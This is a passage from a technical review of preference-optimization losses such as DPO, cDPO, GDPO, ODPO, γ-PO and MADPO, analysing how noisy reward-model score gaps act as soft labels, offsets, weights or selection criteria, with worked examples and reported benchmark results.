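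Choosing the best and worst of several responses also selects for overestimated gaps. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) samples five responses to each prompt and pairs the two with the highest and lowest reward-model scores. Under the Gaussian assumptions above, such pairs would have an average measured gap of 2.0 but an average true gap of 1.3. Fewer than 4% would have the wrong label, compared with 20% of random pairs.

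### The gap as a soft label

The simplest way to train on a soft label p is to use the cDPO loss with p in place of 1 − ε. The weight is p − σ(u), which reaches zero when the model's preference matches the label. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different loss, GDPO. It replaces the probability of the first response with π(y₁)ᵖ π(y₂)¹⁻ᵖ and that of the second with π(y₁)¹⁻ᵖ π(y₂)ᵖ, in both the policy and the reference model. These are weighted geometric averages, and the method ignores their normalising constants. Substituting them into the DPO loss gives

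−log σ((2p − 1)u), with weight (2p − 1)σ(−(2p − 1)u).

GDPO is therefore DPO with a smaller β for less certain pairs. For p = 0.75, the weights are:

| Loss | u = −2 | u = 0 | u = 2 | u = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| cDPO with soft label | 0.63 | 0.25 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| GDPO | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

cDPO and GDPO give every pair the same weight at u = 0, namely p − ½. This already provides some protection against score noise, because most wrong labels come with small measured gaps. In the Gaussian example, wrong labels make up 20% of the pairs but have only about 10% of the starting weight under either loss.

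cDPO then stops raising the margin at the log-odds of the soft label, while GDPO keeps raising it. At u = 4, GDPO gives a pair with p = 0.75 more weight than DPO does, so it delays learning from uncertain pairs but does not limit it. GDPO's gradient disappears completely only at p = ½.

The GDPO paper argues that cDPO focuses too much on matching probabilities. For a pair with p = ½, cDPO pushes the margin back to zero, although either response would be fine. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, cDPO fitted the preference data accurately but produced a policy most likely to choose a low-reward action. DPO and GDPO put more probability on high-reward actions. However, the simulation built each policy by multiplying the data distribution by exp(reward), so a policy with accurate rewards will stay close to the data distribution if low-reward actions are common in it. A smaller β would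 also move the policy towards higher rewards, without making the estimated preferences less accurate.

The paper reports consistent gains on Reddit summaries, HH-RLHF dialogue and a planning task, using soft labels from the language model PaLM 2-L. The gains were largest when most of the data had moderately confident labels, a setting where cDPO did poorly. The experiments used a larger β for GDPO than for DPO to make up for the smaller weights, so they don't test soft labels at a fixed β.

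### The gap as an offset

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put the gap inside the sigmoid. Their loss, ODPO, is

−log σ(u − o), with o = α · f(measured gap),

where f is an increasing function and α sets the size of the offset o. They derive it by adding independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each implicit reward. The probability that the chosen response still wins is then σ(u), as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the probability that it wins by more than o is σ(u − o). ODPO maximises the second probability.

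The weight is σ(o − u), so pairs with a wide score gap start with more weight and keep it longer. With an offset of 2, a pair starts at 0.88 and drops to 0.50 only when its margin reaches 2. As in SimPO, the pair still contributes to training after its margin passes the offset.

Noise in the offset has the same effect on the average weight as noise in the margin, since the loss contains only their difference. It also creates a bias, because the label and the offset come from the same scores. For example, for pairs with a true gap of 0.5, with α = 1 and f the identity, the offset averages 0.79 when the label is correct, which is larger than the true gap. When the label is wrong, the offset averages 0.42 and pushes the margin further in the wrong direction. A function f that flattens at large gaps would limit the harm from extreme overestimates.

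Amini and colleagues tested ODPO by training GPT2-Large to write positive movie reviews and another language model to avoid toxic text, with classifiers scoring the responses. They compared the reward and KL divergence of many runs and identified the Pareto front, the runs that no other run matched or beat on both measures. With 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 sentiment pairs, ODPO runs made up 100%, 66% and 100% of the front. With 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 toxicity pairs, they made up 100%, 100% and 57%. In a summarisation task with offsets from human ratings, ODPO's summaries beat human-written ones more often than DPO's did. The sentiment and toxicity results provide little evidence about score noise, because the evaluation treats the classifier scores as the true rewards.

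*TUR-DPO* adds a reward difference inside the sigmoid, where ODPO subtracts one. Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, use the loss

−w log σ(u + γ · reward gap),

where γ is a constant and w is a weight between a fixed minimum and 1. If the external reward already explains why the chosen response won, the policy has less left to learn from the pair. At u = 0 with a gap of 2 and both constants set to 1, the weight is 0.12, against 0.88 under ODPO.

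γ-PO, the method of Sun and colleagues, also uses a separate target for each pair, but takes it from the policy's own margin. The external scores determine only the labels. The loss is −log σ(u − γᵢ), and each batch chooses its targets by minimising

average of −log σ(uᵢ − γᵢ) + τ · KL(p ‖ uniform), where pᵢ = γᵢ / Σⱼγⱼ.

The first term pushes the targets down, especially for pairs with small or negative margins, and the KL term keeps them from becoming too unequal. Wide-margin pairs therefore get higher targets and more weight than narrow-margin pairs. *AMaPO*, by Deng and colleagues, does the opposite and gives large offsets only to misranked pairs.

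γ-PO gives only limited protection against wrong labels. If the standard target is 1, a misranked pair at u = −1 has a weight of 0.88, and lowering its target all the way to zero reduces the weight only to 0.73. Sun and colleagues also interpret γ-PO as label smoothing, with more smoothing for ambiguous pairs. But their formula gives a negative smoothing rate when a correctly ranked pair gets a lower target. It matches the values of the two losses, not their gradients, and raising a target increases a pair's weight whereas smoothing reduces it.

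The reported improvement from γ-PO averages 4.4% across four instruction-tuned models. Combined with SimPO, γ-PO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.1% to 39.0%, though the uncorrected win rate rose only from 33.3% to 34.3%. For Mistral 7B, the ArenaHard win rate rose from 20.7% to 22.9%.

### The gap as a weight

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, trains a reward model on the preference data and then uses its gap to weight each pair's DPO loss. Let d be the gap in the direction of the recorded label, so that d is negative when the reward model disagrees with the label. The method, MADPO, uses the loss −w(d) log σ(u), with

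w(d) = σ(cd)/σ(d) if d > −τ, and w(d) = 1 otherwise.

The coefficient c is above 1 when the gap is smaller than the threshold τ and below 1 when the gap is larger. For a pair whose label agrees with the reward model, w lies between ½ and 2, so it changes that pair's gradient only modestly.

The weight has a clearer effect when similar pairs have conflicting labels. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model is correct, a response with a reward advantage of d wins a share σ(d) of the comparisons. For gaps below the threshold, the weights change this share to σ(cd), so DPO learns a margin of cd instead of d, or twice the true gap when c = 2.

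For wide gaps, c is below 1 and should reduce the margin, but Rho sets w to 1 when the reward model strongly disagrees with the label, because the weight could otherwise become very large. This cap removes most of the intended reduction. At a gap of 4 with c = 0.5, the resting margin is 3.9, compared with 2 for the uncapped weight. That fits Rho's ablation, in which most of the improvement came from amplifying close pairs.

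An error in the gap also shifts the target. For close pairs, an error of n shifts the resting margin by (c − 1)n, which is the full error when c = 2. Rho warns that strong amplification risks overfitting to noise, but also proves that the method is robust to errors in the estimated rewards.

In Rho's experiments on IMDB movie reviews, MADPO beat the next-best method, β-DPO, by 33.3% on high-quality data and by 10.5% on low-quality data. β-DPO adjusts β for each batch according to the policy's average margin. We would expect MADPO's advantage to be smaller on the worse data if amplifying close pairs also amplifies their errors, but a single sentiment task is not enough evidence to confirm this.

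### Do wide or close pairs teach more?

The methods differ sharply in which pairs they weight more. The table gives starting weights at u = 0, with σ(gap) as the soft label. The offset in ODPO and the added term in TUR-DPO both equal the gap, and TUR-DPO uses w = 1. For MADPO, c is 2 at the smaller gap and 0.5 at the larger one.

| Method | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |
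| cDPO with soft label, GDPO | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| ODPO | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| MADPO | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| TUR-DPO | 0.38 | 0.12 |

Pairs with larger measured reward gaps are more likely to be labelled correctly. In the Gaussian example, keeping only the 40% with the largest gaps reduces the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 4%. But about 70% of the discarded labels are correct, and those pairs may show distinctions that the model hasn't learned.

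Huang and colleagues combine the external gap with the policy's own margin. Their measure, alignment potential, is

|reward gap| − |policy margin|.

The measure gives a high score to pairs that the scorer separates widely but the model doesn't yet separate. Every DPO margin is zero before training, so the measure uses SimPO's margin instead. The scale of that margin depends on β. With a very small β, the measure ranks pairs by reward gap alone, and with a very large β, it ranks them by policy margin alone, smallest first.

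Taking the absolute value of the policy margin guards against wrong labels. Without it, the mislabelled pair from before would score 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, because the model strongly favours the response that the scorer rated lower. With it, the pair scores 0.7, below the average of 1.3. GPT-4's judgments also matched the labels more often on pairs selected with the absolute value. However, the measure ranks a correctly labelled pair equally low when the model strongly favours the wrong response.

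In a preliminary experiment, Huang and colleagues used SimPO to train Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential, about 24,000. Compared with training on a random 40%, this improved length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 2.5 and 6.2 percentage points, respectively, and ArenaHard win rates by 4.7 and 7.1. It also beat selecting pairs by large reward gaps alone or small policy margins alone. Their theory predicts that selecting the pairs furthest from their targets at least halves the number of training steps, but it assumes that the true rewards are known.

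The main experiments used each measure to choose 10,000 extra pairs from prompts that a language model had rewritten. For Llama trained with DPO, selection by reward gap gave a length-controlled win rate of 40.0%, below the 42.7% from adding 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback prompts. Selection by alignment potential gave 42.8%, only slightly above the ordinary prompts, but its lead was larger on the uncorrected win rate (45.0% against 41.7%). With SimPO, selection by reward gap gave a length-controlled win rate of 41.1%, above the 35.8% from ordinary prompts, and alignment potential gave 43.8%.

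Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts instead of pairs. They sample several responses to each prompt, compute σ(reward gap) for every pair of responses, and take the variance of these probabilities. A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" produces nearly identical answers and so a low variance. They prove that when the probabilities come from the policy's own rewards, the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. As stated, this bound cannot hold for labelled pairs at the first step of DPO, because all margins are zero then, so the variance is zero too, but the gradient is not. A second version of the bound uses an external reward model and adds terms for errors in its scores and for changes in the policy.

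Their experiments support the method better. Selecting prompts by variance worked better than selecting them by reward gap with reward models of 1B, 3B and 8B parameters. On UltraFeedback with its original annotations, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance worked better than training on the full dataset. The sigmoid may help because it limits how much one badly overestimated gap can contribute. Noise still raises the variance of uninformative prompts. With the errors assumed above, a prompt with equally good responses has an expected variance of about 0.025, compared with 0.057 for a prompt whose true gaps have a standard deviation of 1.

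A higher score doesn't necessarily make a comparison more useful, according to Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. They study reward models trained on pairs whose chosen response is the best of N samples. In a version where the rejected response is an independent sample and each single response is rare, the learned gap between two responses is approximately

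(N − 1) log(F/F′).

F and F′ are the shares of possible responses that the two responses beat. If one beats 90% and the other beats 50%, the learned gap is 0.6 at N = 2 and 4.1 at N = 8. The gap between the same two responses therefore depends on how the developer built the dataset.

A larger N therefore makes each comparison clearer, but it also concentrates the chosen responses near the top and leaves few comparisons between middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when most of the budget goes to generating responses. Their theory assumes noise-free labels. When the scores are noisy, a large N also selects responses whose scores are too high.

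### Does it help to know how uncertain a score is?

The calculations above assume the same error for every score, but a reward model may be much less reliable on unusual prompts. Some researchers train an ensemble of reward models and estimate uncertainty from the spread of their scores. Others estimate it from a single model with a Laplace approximation, which treats the uncertainty in the model's parameters as Gaussian.

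*RewardUQ* (2026) compares these approaches in a common framework. Each model gives a score r and an uncertainty estimate, and the framework uses them to compute upper and lower bounds on the score. A predicted preference counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. A good method makes many confident correct predictions and few confident wrong ones, and its probability bounds are consistent with the observed preferences. Model size and initialisation affected the results most. Much of the earlier work started from general-purpose language models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that it would have done better with models already trained as reward models.

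The overlap test is conservative when the errors in the two scores are independent. If each error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the intervals extend two standard deviations on each side, the scores must differ by more than 2 before the intervals separate, which is 2.8 standard deviations of the error in the gap. An ensemble's uncertainty estimate can also fail to reflect mistakes its members share. If they all learned to overrate long answers, their scores will agree and the estimated uncertainty will be low.

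Evidence that better uncertainty estimates improve the policy is still limited. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2025) trains the policy to reproduce the preferences of a family of reward models, which made training more robust to shifts in the distribution of preference annotations. This result supports using several reward models, but it doesn't show that a developer can identify which individual scores are wrong.

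Abas and colleagues lower the weight w for uncertain pairs and report consistent gains over DPO, especially in mathematics, reasoning and question answering. To estimate the uncertainty in a response's reasoning, they extract a graph of its claims several times, measure how much the graphs differ, and add the uncertainty about whether each claim is correct. Their method also adds a reward for factual accuracy and well-structured reasoning, so the overall gains don't isolate the effect of the uncertainty weights.

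Abas and colleagues also point out a risk with any weight based on scores. Weighting pairs leaves the estimated preferences unbiased only if the weight doesn't depend on which label the pair received. When the same scores determine both the label and the weight, one error can reverse the label and increase the pair's weight. Their bound on the resulting bias is proportional to (1 − w_min)ε, where w_min is the smallest weight allowed, so keeping the weights closer together limits the bias. A second reward model with independent errors could provide the weights instead, so that an error that reversed the label would not also affect the pair's weight.
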